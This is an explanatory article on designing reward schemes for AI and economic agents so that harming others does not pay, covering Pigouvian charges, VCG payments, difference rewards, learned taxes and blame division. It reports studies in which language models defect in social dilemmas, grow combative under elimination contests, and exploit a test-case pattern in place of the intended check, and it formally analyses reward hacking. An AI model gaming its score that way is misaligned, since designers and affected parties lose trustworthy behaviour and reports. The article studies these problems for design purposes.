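# Designing reward structures so that agents cannot profit from harm to others: penalties, externalities and shared scores

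## When does a scoring rule let an agent profit from harm?

A reward structure is the rule that turns the actions of one or more agents into scores. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that buys supplies for a company or an assistant that runs on a large language model. Its score, or reward, is the number it is trained or instructed to raise. When several agents share an environment, one can often raise its score with an action that makes another worse off. Economists and computer scientists have proposed many rules to prevent this. Some charge an agent for the harm it causes or give a whole group one score. Others rely on fines, expulsion, threats from the injured party or payments between agents. Such a rule can remove the gain from harm, but it can also leave the gain in place and change only who is harmed, when, or how.

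Economists use the word externality for a harm that falls on people who had no part in a transaction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents that place orders: one order can change a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and the risks workers face, though none of them was a party to the decision to let the agent act. In score design, the word has a slightly different meaning and covers any effect of an agent's action on others that does not enter that agent's own score. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which AI crawlers, programs that download web pages as training data, competed for material from small code-hosting websites and sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down. If a crawler is scored on the number of pages it downloads, the harm to those websites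 does not lower its score.

Welfare is the sum of the results of everyone affected, including those who have no score. An outsider is someone who can be harmed but whose result is in no agent's score. Welfare could be measured in other ways, since a sum ignores how unequal the results are. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sum with two measures that give weight to fairness, across 1,535 invented two-player conflicts. In 90% of them, the same outcome was best by all three measures.

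### Two producers and a pond

Producers A and B share a pond, and each chooses one of three actions. Clean production earns 6. Dumping waste in the pond earns 10 and lowers the other producer's result by 5. Dumping waste downstream earns 9 and doesn't affect the other producer, but it lowers the result of a resident, C, by 8. C makes no choices and has no score. Each cell of the table gives the results of A, B and C in that order, with welfare in brackets.

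| | B clean | B dumps in pond | B dumps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean | 6, 6, 0 (12) | 1, 10, 0 (11) | 6, 9, −8 (7) |
| A dumps in pond | 10, 1, 0 (11) | 5, 5, 0 (10) | 10, 4, −8 (6) |
| A dumps downstream | 9, 6, −8 (7) | 4, 10, −8 (6) | 9, 9, −16 (2) |

Suppose each producer has an "own score", which counts only its own result. If B stays clean, A gets 6 from clean production, 10 from dumping in the pond and 9 from dumping downstream. If B dumps in the pond, each of these figures is 5 lower. Whatever B does, A gets 4 more from dumping in the pond than from clean production, and 1 more than from dumping downstream. B faces the same figures, so both dump in the pond and each gets 5, for a total of 10. If both had stayed clean, each would have got 6, for a total of 12.

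If both producers dump in the pond, their choices form an equilibrium, which means no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the term deviation gain for the most an agent can add to its score by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. At an equilibrium, every agent's deviation gain is zero. Both producers staying clean is not an equilibrium, because each then has a deviation gain of 4. In a social dilemma such as this one, each agent gains from a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it.

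### Relative scores

A designer can also include the rival's result in the score. A relative score compares an agent's result with its rivals', here by subtracting the rival's result from the agent's own. A shared score adds up a group's results. Whoever writes an AI agent's score chooses its aim, but people adopt these aims without a designer. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, asked 56 university participants to divide money between themselves and a stranger. They classed about 59% as prosocial (a type that includes people who maximise the joint sum), 35% as individualistic (maximising their own result) and 3% as competitive (maximising the difference).

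All three scores equal the agent's own result plus *w* times the rival's result, where *w* is 0 for an own score, −1 for a relative score and 1 for a score that the two producers share. If a harmful action raises the agent's result by *g* and lowers the rival's by *h*, compared with clean production, the agent's score changes by *g* − *wh*. For the pond, *g* is 4 and *h* is 5. For dumping downstream, *g* is 3 and *h* is 0, because the harm falls on C.

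| Score | *w* | Gain from the pond | Gain from dumping downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Relative | −1 | 9 | 3 |
| Shared by A and B | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Under a relative score, dumping in the pond gains a producer 9 instead of 4, because the rival's loss of 5 counts as a gain. Both producers still end up with 5, but for a different reason, which calls for a different remedy. Under own scores, a producer dumps for the extra 4. If dumping became so expensive that it earned only 2, a producer with an own score would not dump. A producer with a relative score still would, because it would give up 4 compared with not dumping while its rival lost 5, leaving it 1 ahead. Since harming the rival is now worth points in itself, dumping raises a producer's relative score as long as it earns more than 1.

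Relative scores also remove the common interest in stopping the dumping. The scores of A and B always add up to zero, so each gets 0 if both stay clean and still gets 0 if both dump and ruin the pond.

Any contest with one prize for the best performer works in much the same way. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out that the contestants' chances of winning add up to 1, so whatever lowers a rival's chance raises somebody else's. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested this with students in groups of four. One acted as employer and set the gap between a winner's prize and two equal losers' prizes. The other three, the workers, each chose how much to produce and how much to sabotage, and a point of sabotage took one point off the output of both rivals. Effort *e* cost *e*²/70 and sabotage *s* cost *s*²/20. Luck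 could shift anyone's output by up to 60 points either way, and with that much luck, one more point of effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120. A self-interested worker increases each until the next point costs as much as it brings in, which happens when effort is 7/24 of the prize gap and sabotage is 1/12 of it. With a gap of 120, each worker would produce 35 points and choose 10 points of sabotage, so the three together would make 105 points of output and destroy 60 of them.

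The students' effort and sabotage both changed in the predicted direction, rising with the prize gap. Sabotage fell when the experimenters called it "sabotage". It also fell when the group could exchange messages, partly because groups then agreed on equal prizes. But employers use relative pay to make people work, and in this model a self-interested worker produces nothing under equal prizes because there is nothing extra to win.

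There is some evidence that language models also react to a contest. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of that year debated a task as a group. In one version, each model was told that the discussion would have a single winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, a rating of competitive behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18 and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with one right answer, the changes were much smaller: the behaviour rating rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The rating covers boasting, flattery and alarmist language as well as attacks on rivals, and boasting rose most, so only part of the increase is harm to another agent. Because the prompt combined a contest with a threat of removal, it is also unclear how much each contributed.

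### What current models do in a social dilemma

When each agent is scored only on its own points, two recent studies found that most of the language models tested act selfishly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas once each, with the instruction to maximise their own points. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same form as the choice between clean production and the pond, since cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Five of the six models defected (took the selfish action), in most games 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated in about half of its choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on the prisoner's dilemma, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. All eight defected essentially every time, and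 GPT-4o was again the exception.

A model that defects after being told to maximise its own points is following instructions, but its behaviour also depends a good deal on how the game is presented. When Cobben and colleagues showed models only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time. When the researchers presented the same kind of game as a realistic story, such as a defence minister choosing between limiting autonomous weapons and building them faster, the models cooperated in 47% of cases, with rates ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Designers therefore cannot predict a model's behaviour from the payoffs alone, or assume that a cooperative model will still cooperate when the payoffs are explicit.

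*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measured how closely stronger models follow their own incentives. An agent could collect a small reward, or give it up and pay a fee to look up a hidden danger that threatened another agent. The team gained if it looked. With the partner's behaviour fixed in advance, the agent itself gained only if its share of the team's reward exceeded 0.35 plus the fee, so at a fee of 0.10 it needed a share above 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked in none of the cases just below the break-even share and in all of the cases just above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking lowered its own score. It looked less often in the full game, where the partners were free to act, doing so in 55.6% of episodes with no fee and 5.6% with a fee of 0.15.

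### Closed and moved loopholes

An agent profits from harm when a harmful action gives it a higher score than its best harmless action would, assuming the other agents keep their choices. A rule closes a loophole if the agent can no longer profit from any harmful action. It moves the loophole if the agent can no longer profit from the old harmful action but another harmful action becomes its best choice.

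The test checks whether a scoring rule rewards harm, but agents sometimes do harm that isn't rewarded. In a tournament of ten AI agents that competed for approval points, *MemeEconomy* (2026) found that nine would have scored higher without their harmful picks. Harm was already unprofitable for those nine, so changing the score could not have removed a profit from it. The test also treats all harm as worth stopping. This is right for the two producers, because the pond adds 4 for one producer and takes 5 from the other, and dumping downstream adds 3 and takes 8. Elsewhere an action may do more good than harm, and a rule that stops it would then leave the group worse off overall.

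The simplest rule is an effective ban on dumping in the pond. Clean production earns 6 and dumping downstream earns 9, so both producers dump downstream, and each gets 9 instead of the 5 it had before the ban. This shifts the harm to C, who loses 16, more than the previous victim lost. Welfare falls from 10 to 2, but the producers' total score rises from 10 to 18, so anyone who watched only their scores would call the ban a success.

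An agent can also shift harm to a later time. Willis and colleagues use a game in which players harvest a stock that grows back. With four players and a stock of 16, restraint yields each player 2 a round and intensive harvesting yields 4. If all four show restraint, the stock recovers fully after each round and each player collects 40 over 20 rounds. If all four harvest intensively in the first round, each collects 4 and the stock is gone for good. A score that covers only one round favours intensive harvesting, and a penalty for damage within that round would not apply because the loss comes in later rounds.

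An agent can also profit from harm through actions that nobody measures. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Microsoft's former practice of ranking employees against one another, under which staff withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead, a kind of harm that leaves little trace. In Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method for improving prompts raised one model's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had picked up a pattern in the test cases that revealed the danger. When Malenfant changed the pattern, team success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. Nobody was harmed in these experiments, but a score that counted only team success would not have shown whether agents were looking up the danger or relying on the pattern.

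If a rule forbids only harm above a limit, agents can still profit from harm up to that limit. Suppose that producers can dump any part of their waste in the pond, that the gain and the damage are both proportional to the amount dumped, and that a rule forbids damage above 4. A producer then dumps four fifths of its waste and earns 9.2, more than it would get from clean production or from dumping downstream. If both producers do this, each ends with 5.2, less than the 6 each would have had by staying clean.

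Finally, an agent can use the enforcement process itself to harm others. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish punishment, which responds to a broken norm, from sabotage, which serves the saboteur, but add that the two become indistinguishable when a powerful party can bend the norm in its own favour. Relative scores make this problem worse, because A gains 5 points from a false report that gets B fined 5, exactly as much as A could gain by damaging B through the pond.

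## What if each agent is charged for the harm it causes?

A designer can allow a harmful action but reduce the agent's score by the amount of harm the action does to everyone else. Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

### Pigouvian taxes

If an action raises an agent's own result by *g* and lowers other people's results by a total of *h*, a charge of *h* leaves the agent with a net gain of *g* − *h*. Welfare changes by the same amount, so the agent gains only when welfare rises. Because this holds for every action open to the agent, its best choice, given what the others do, is also the best for welfare.

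In the example of the two producers, dumping in the pond does 5 units of harm to the other producer, and dumping downstream does 8 units of harm to the resident, C. The table shows what each action earns a producer while the other stays clean.

| | Clean | Dump in pond | Dump downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Charge of 5 on pond dumping only | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Full charge on both kinds of dumping | 6 | 5 | 1 |

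The ranking is the same whatever the other producer does, so under the full charge both producers stay clean and welfare reaches 12, the highest total in the game. If the charge covers only the pond, both dump downstream and welfare falls to 2, as it did under the ban on pond dumping. Neither charge collects any money, so revenue cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

A charge does better than a ban when a harmful action is worth more than the damage it does. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, describe two oil refineries that each earn $0.20 a litre and can make up to 100 million litres a day. A ton of greenhouse gas does $190 of damage, and one refinery emits twice as much as the other at the same output. Without a charge, both run at full capacity and emit 302,664 tons a day, causing about $57.5 million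 of damage while earning $40 million in profit. When they are charged $190 a ton, the cleaner refinery cuts its output to 62.7 million litres a day and the dirtier one to 50.7 million. Emissions fall by about 90% but output by only 43%, because the last litres produced cause most of the pollution. Daily profit minus damage rises from a loss of about $17.5 million to a gain of about $17.4 million, whereas a ban on emissions would have closed both refineries.

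The right charge can depend on what everybody else is doing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses Pigou's classic example of two roads. One always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes. A toll equal to *x*, the delay that one more driver imposes on the rest, makes taking the second road equivalent to a trip of 2*x* hours. Drivers then divide equally, because 2*x* equals 1 when *x* is one half. Garrido-Merchán points out that better training would not have brought the average down to 45 minutes, because when everyone takes the second road, each driver is already making the best individual choice.

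However, the toll leaves the drivers no better off. Those on the second road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half hour, and those on the first road still spend an hour. The whole benefit becomes toll revenue, so the drivers gain only if somebody returns the money to them.

To set this toll, the designer must know how traffic affects delay. In *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Cui, Fazel and Du (2024) studied a designer who doesn't know this and can only announce tolls, watch the resulting traffic pattern and try again.

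### Groves and Clarke payments

Often only the agents know how much they would gain or lose, and they have reasons to lie about it. If A's charge depends on what A says about the damage, A will understate it. If B receives compensation for its loss, B will exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973, gets honest answers by separating what an agent reports from what it pays. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) sets it out in three steps:

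1. Each agent reports what every possible decision would be worth to it.
2. The organiser picks the decision with the highest reported total.
3. The organiser charges each agent for its effect on the others.

Let *v*ⱼ(*x*) be agent *j*'s reported value for decision *x*, and let *x*\* be the decision that the organiser picks. Agent *i* then pays

*p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*), summed over every agent *j* except *i*.

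Here *h*ᵢ can be any amount that the organiser calculates from the other agents' reports alone. Payments of this form are called Groves payments. The agent ends up with its own value for *x*\*, plus everyone else's reported value for *x*\*, minus *h*ᵢ. It cannot change *h*ᵢ, so it does best when the sum of the first two terms is as high as possible. The organiser picks the decision with the highest reported total, so the agent does best by reporting its true values, whatever the others report.

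Clarke's version sets *h*ᵢ to the highest total the other agents could have had if agent *i* had taken no part. Agent *i* then pays exactly what the others lose because it takes part.

Suppose A needs permission to dump in the pond, only A knows its gain and only B knows its loss. If A would gain 7 and B would lose 5, the organiser allows the dumping. Without A, B would have lost nothing, so A pays 5 and keeps 2. This payment is again the Pigouvian tax, but the organiser didn't need to know the harm in advance to set it. If A would gain only 4, the organiser refuses. A could claim a gain of 6 and get permission, but it would still pay 5 and end up 1 worse off.

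When the organiser refuses, though, B pays. Without B, A would have dumped and gained 4, so B's presence costs A 4, and B owes that amount for a clean pond. Clarke's version charges whoever changes the decision and gives neither side a prior right to the pond. Ng and colleagues describe the same problem in a sale, where an owner who keeps a good has to pay for keeping it.

Their remedy is a different *h*ᵢ, under which nobody pays anything if things stay as they are, so A and B pay nothing if the organiser refuses to let A dump in the pond. If A would gain 7 from dumping and B would lose 5, A pays 5 and B receives 7, and the organiser has to cover the missing 2. It can't just pass A's 5 on to B, because B would then be setting its own compensation. B could report a loss of 6.9, and A would still dump and pay 6.9. B stays honest only if its compensation depends on A's report, which makes it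 7 rather than the 5 that A pays.

Clarke's version can leave a surplus instead. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values item X at 6, another values item Y at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The first two bidders win, because 6 plus 5 is more than 9. Without the first bidder, the third would have won both items, and the others' total value would have been 9. It is now 5, so the first bidder pays the difference of 4. The second bidder pays 3, because the others' total falls from 9 to 6. The organiser collects 7, and returning that money in a way that depended on the bids would again give the bidders a reason to misstate their values.

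Payments can add up to exactly zero if the designer accepts a weaker guarantee. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) describes one such mechanism, AGV, in which each agent receives a payment equal to the expected effect of its report on the others, who share the cost equally. But an agent does best by telling the truth only if it expects the others to be truthful too, and the organiser needs to know beforehand how likely the various reports are.

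Language models raise a further difficulty, because VCG assumes that each agent has one definite value for each decision. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that VCG's guarantee can fail when an agent's preferences depend on its prompt. Whatever the payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honest reporting the worse choice. In the pond example, an agent acting for B might put B's loss at 5 under one prompt and at 3 under another. With A's gain at 4, the pond would stay clean under the first prompt but not the second. The theorem doesn't show how common such assignments are, but Cobben and colleagues found that the same payoffs produce very different choices when a story surrounds them, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived prompts.

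### Charging for harm over time

A single decision can do damage for many rounds. Ng and colleagues extended VCG to agents that learn as they go, in a setting that covers almost any environment and any learning method. At every step, each agent submits a value for every combination of actions the group could take. The mechanism picks the combination with the highest total value and charges each agent its Clarke payment. An agent's score for that step is its reward minus the charge. To value an action correctly, an agent has to include the rewards it expects later and subtract the charges it expects to pay later.

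They illustrate this with a factory that can make two units of a product, one per time step. Two buyers are there from the start and value a unit at 100 and 80. A third, who values it at 60, arrives a step later. The first two buyers get the units, in either order, and each pays 60, which is what the third buyer loses by going without.

Ng and colleagues proved that under this protocol an agent does best by reporting its true values if all the others do so too, and that no agent loses by taking part as long as the values are never negative. Both results assume that the agents know exactly how the environment works. In practice, agents have to learn this, and Ng and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was harder to get agents to report honestly while they were still learning their own values.

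The protocol also counts only the harm that its victims can foresee. In another of the paper's examples, a treasure lies 100 steps away, and an agent that looks only 50 steps ahead values it at zero. By the same logic, that agent would report no loss from damage that will reach it in 100 steps, and whoever caused the damage would not be charged. C is not an agent and submits no values, so nobody would be charged for harming C either, unless somebody reported the harm on C's behalf.

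A designer who cannot put a price on harm can instead cap the amount and let agents trade permits. Ng and colleagues tested this with the two refineries, using a cap of 15,000 tons a day and five auctions of 3,000 permits each. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. When both refineries bid what each lot was worth to them, they paid a total of $11.2 million, about $750 a permit. Ng and colleagues then let a simple learning algorithm choose the bids. When each learner had its own score, the average price fell to $100 a permit. With a shared score, it fell to zero, although the learners never exchanged messages. With a relative score, it stayed at around $550 because each learner gained from making the other pay.

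The cap limited emissions to 15,000 tons in every version, so the cheap permits did not add to the pollution, but the payment for it collapsed. If the designer had used the auction price to estimate what pollution was worth to the refineries, the estimate would have been zero for the learners with a shared score.

### Difference rewards

Machine-learning researchers arrived at a very similar formula from another direction. They wanted to tell each member of a team how much its own action had contributed to the group's result. The difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done something else:

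*D*ᵢ = *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)

In this formula, *u* is the group's result, *a* is the set of actions the agents took, *a*₋ᵢ is that set without agent *i*'s action, and *c*ᵢ is a fixed baseline action. Agent *i* cannot influence the subtracted term, so it can raise its difference reward only by raising the group's result. Garrido-Merchán proves that the equilibria are therefore the same as if every agent received *u* itself.

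For the pond, let *u* be welfare and let B stay clean. If the baseline is that A produces nothing, welfare without A is 6. A's difference reward is then 12 − 6 = 6 for clean production, 11 − 6 = 5 for dumping in the pond and 7 − 6 = 1 for dumping downstream, the same scores as under the full Pigouvian charge. If the baseline is clean production, the rewards are 0, −1 and −5, each 6 lower than before. Because changing the baseline shifts every reward by the same amount, it affects how much an agent receives or owes, and perhaps whether its owner wants to take part, but not which action is best.

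This stops being true if the agent can influence the baseline. In Garrido-Merchán's auction, the organiser calculates what the others could have achieved without the first bidder, allowing the items to be reassigned among them. If the organiser instead left the other items where they were, the first bidder's absence would help nobody, and the bidder would pay nothing. A bidder who valued item X at 1 could then claim to value it at 6, win it for free and gain 1, while welfare fell from 9 to 6. This baseline fails because the bidder's own report determines where the other items go.

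A baseline taken from the past has a similar weakness. If a producer pays only for damage above the previous round's level, it pays 5 the first time it dumps in the pond and then nothing while it keeps dumping. Dumping earns it 4 a round, so it comes out ahead from the second round on.

### Learning the tax

The formulas above give the charge when the harm is known. *LOPT* (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax), by Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025), uses a separate learning agent to find the charge by trial and error. Hua and colleagues had published a short version of the idea in 2023. The design resembles the AI Economist, an earlier simulation in which a planner also learned to tax agents that were themselves learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), high-skill agents in that simulation learned to shift their income over time to avoid tax.

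The planner observes the whole environment and every agent's action. At each step, it sets two rates for each agent. The tax rate is the share of the agent's reward that the planner takes, and the allowance rate is the share of the collected taxes that the agent gets back. The agents learn from their rewards after tax, while the planner's own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards before tax. A term in the planner's training pushes taxes and allowances towards balance, and the planner can save money in a bank for later steps.

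Hua and colleagues define an action's externality as the difference between the welfare the group could achieve if everyone acted for the best and its welfare if this one agent deviates. They prove that some combination of rates reproduces a charge of this size, and that a welfare-maximising planner will arrive at a charge with the same qualitative effect. Both proofs ignore the agents' influence on one another by treating the others' actions as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is correct while the others' behaviour is fixed but wrong while all the agents are still learning, as they are in the experiments.

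Their definition also differs from the textbook charge, the Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm to others, *h*. Their formula instead measures the net loss in welfare, *h* − *g*, where *g* is the gain to the agent causing the harm. If B is clean and A dumps in the pond, welfare falls from 12 to 11, so the externality by their formula is 1. A charge of 1 would leave A with 9, still more than the 6 it gets from clean production. A charge of *h* − *g* deters an action only if the harm is more than twice the gain. This does not undermine the experiments, because the planner learns whatever rates raise welfare instead of applying the formula, and these rates can be higher.

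Hua and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Escape Room, an agent that walks through the door gets 10, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. An agent scored only on its own result has no incentive to pull the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of which has to pull, and 8 with three agents, two of which have to pull. The taxed agents reached the best total in both versions in a single step, as the planner took reward from the agent that escaped and rewarded those at the lever. Agents that learned without any such transfers failed completely. An older method, in which agents learn to reward each other, came close to the best total but was unstable.

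In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Clearing waste from the water supply earns nothing, but apples stop growing if nobody does it. The taxed agents came close to the best possible total reward with two agents on small maps, and did better than the other methods with five agents on a larger one. In one run with five agents, two only picked apples, one only cleaned and two did both. The two pickers were taxed heavily, and the cleaner's reward came from allowances. The rival methods built for social dilemmas date from 2018 to 2020, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the tax would do against newer ones.

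Nobody outside the group could be harmed in either game. In the pond example, a planner rewarded with the sum of the two producers' results would steer both of them downstream, which would harm C. The tax protects C only if the planner's own reward includes C's results. The tax is also a share of income, so the planner can't charge an agent while it earns nothing. An agent that damages a rival now and profits later would escape the tax at least until then.

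Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, drops the assumption that the party in charge knows what the agents want. An agent's actions affect a second party, the principal, which can attach payments to actions but doesn't know the agent's rewards. The principal first tries out payments to learn which ones change the agent's choices, then uses what it learned to steer the agent. Helou proves that the average loss of welfare per round shrinks towards zero over time, provided that the agent explores enough and learns reasonably well from experience. Payments in this model only go to the agent, so it earns a bonus for restraint instead of paying a fine for harm. The bonus has the same effect on the agent's choice as a fine would. A producer that gets 5 for staying clean has 11 from clean production against 10 from the pond, the same gap of 1 that a tax of 5 produces.

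### Harm that several agents cause together

So far, each harm has had one cause. Suppose instead that A and B can each release a chemical that is harmless by itself, but the two chemicals together poison C's well, and C loses 10. Each producer gains 6 from its release. The total gain is 0 if neither releases its chemical, 6 if one does, and 12 − 10 = 2 if both do, so the best outcome is for exactly one of them to release its chemical.

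When A and B both release their chemicals, either could have prevented all the damage by holding back. If each is charged for the difference it makes, each is therefore charged 10, and the total is twice the actual damage. The charges do deter them, because each would be left with −4. One of them therefore stops, and the total gain rises to 6.

A designer who wants the charges to add up to the damage can divide the 10 equally. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint result, averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined in, and with two agents like these it gives 5 each. Although these charges add up to the damage, each producer still makes a profit of 1 from releasing its chemical even when the other does the same. Both therefore release their chemicals, and the total gain is only 2.

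A charge based on the difference each agent makes can also fail where an equal split works. Suppose that C loses 10 if either producer dumps, and no more if both do, and that each producer gains 4 by dumping. If both dump, neither could help C by stopping alone, so the charge is zero for both. Both carry on, and the total is 8 − 10 = −2. An equal split would charge them 5 each, more than the 4 they gain, so they would stop. The designer therefore has to know how the harms combine before choosing a rule.

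In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) proposed RECON, a method for dividing the penalty for joint harm among robots. In their main example, a warehouse robot carrying a large shelf causes no trouble by itself, but several of them in the same narrow corridor block human workers. Each robot first plans its own task without regard to side effects. A central monitor with a model of the possible side effects then calculates the joint penalty for all the plans, and a second component divides it among the robots. Finally, each robot plans again, taking its share of the penalty into account.

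To divide the penalty, RECON looks at what Rustagi and Saisubramanian call counterfactual neighbours. These are situations that differ from the actual one only in shared features of the environment that a particular robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Its position stays the same, because moving the robot around would not show how much the large shelf matters. Let *R* be the actual joint penalty, *R*ᵢ the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have brought about and *M* the highest penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each robot gets a weight of

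*b*ᵢ = ½(*M* + *R* − *R*ᵢ)

and its blame is *R* multiplied by its share of the total weight.

If A and B both release their chemicals, *R* and *M* are both 10, and either producer could have brought the penalty down to 0. Both weights are 10, so each producer gets 5 of the blame. If there is also a third producer that could have done nothing to lower the penalty, it still gets a weight of 5, because *M*/2 is part of every agent's weight. The blame is then split 4, 4 and 2. The formula keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to the joint penalty, but it also blames a producer that had no part in the harm.

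RECON also puts the task first, so a robot reduces its blame only by choosing among plans that are as good, or nearly as good, for its own task. This suits a warehouse where a robot can take another corridor with little effect on its task. RECON addresses harm that agents cause because nobody told them about it, but not harm that is profitable. It would not stop either producer from dumping in the pond, since dumping earns much more than clean production.

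Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulations. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots made soup near smelly bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through corridors. When half of the robots could change their plans, RECON consistently led to lower penalties than difference rewards or a method in which each agent considers the others. For 100 robots, the calculation took 4 minutes in the underwater setting and almost three and a half hours in the kitchen. The penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so a single robot already incurred a penalty and each additional robot added less to it. The simulations therefore did not isolate the case that motivates RECON, in which one robot does no harm but two together do.

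They also ran a version of the underwater task with two real wheeled robots. The robots were in a harmful situation 40.33% of the time when they ignored side effects, 38.86% with difference rewards and 10.33% with an extended version of RECON. That version used machine learning to predict penalties for situations the original plans had never reached. Some of the improvement may come from this addition, which the other methods did not have.

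### Measuring the harm and collecting the charge

Every method here needs some measure of harm, but it doesn't always have to be exact. A producer gains 3 by dumping downstream, so any charge above 3 stops it, even if a regulator underestimates the true harm of 8 by half. Dumping in the pond gains 4 and does 5 of harm, so an estimate more than a fifth too low makes it profitable again. Overestimates are also a problem, because they can stop actions whose benefits exceed their harm. RECON's monitor gets its measure from a designer or from human feedback, VCG gets it from the reports of those affected, and the LOPT planner reads it directly from the agents' rewards. Reading rewards directly is easy in a simulation, but a company can't see the rewards of its competitors' agents.

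Calculating the charges can also take a lot of computation. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* notes that, to set each agent's charge, the organiser has to solve the whole planning problem again without that agent. With 100 agents, the organiser has to solve 101 problems for every decision.

Someone must also be able to collect the charge, and it must lower the agent's score. Suppose a crawler's score counts only downloaded pages. If a website fines the crawler's owner, the crawler's best action stays the same until the owner changes the score. Ng and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which an AI system turns everything into paperclips, and argue that a VCG-style market could stop it. As the damage grew, other agents would place more value on stopping production, until stopping had the highest total value across all agents. This would work only if the agents had roughly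 equal standing, since one dominant agent's values could outweigh all the rest. The paperclip maker would also have to submit to the market, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces a powerful agent to do so outside a platform built for the purpose.

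## How do agents get round a charge?

Even if a designer can collect a charge, an agent may still profit from harm. The charge may leave out some of the harm, count it at the wrong time or be smaller than the agent's gain. Raising the charge helps only if it was too small. For example, when the two producers are charged only for dumping in the pond, any charge above 1 makes them dump downstream instead, and raising it further never makes them produce cleanly.

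### Harm that the charge leaves out

Machine-learning researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent learns to raise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

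*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average totals a policy earns under each function. An agent that switches from π to π′ then raises one total and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy total can never make the true total worse.

One example is a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If its score counts two of the rooms, the robot can't raise the score by cleaning fewer rooms. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms.

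Their main theorem shows that unhackable pairs of reward functions are rare. It assumes finitely many situations and actions, at least two actions, and an agent that can reach every situation and freely vary the probabilities of its actions, at least within some small range. Under these assumptions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. This holds however the environment works, and also when the agent uses only policies close to the best or only policies with almost no randomness.

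The true total and the proxy total are each a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Policies with the same true total therefore lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with the same proxy total. Unless the two kinds of surface are parallel, some small change of policy raises one total and lowers the other.

Suppose an agent's score is its own result minus the harm the designer measures. The score then differs from welfare by the unmeasured harm. Under the theorem, score and welfare rank all policies identically only in special cases, such as when the unmeasured harm is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise, some change in behaviour raises the score and lowers welfare. The theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment, so with several agents it applies to each while the others keep their policies.

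This is a very strict standard, and a charge can fail it and still work. Suppose the designer charges the correct 5 for the pond but only 4 for dumping downstream, half the true harm. If B stays clean, A faces these figures:

| A's policy | A's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 12 |
| Dump in pond | 5 | 11 |
| Dump downstream | 5 | 7 |
| Clean half the time, downstream half the time | 5.5 | 9.5 |

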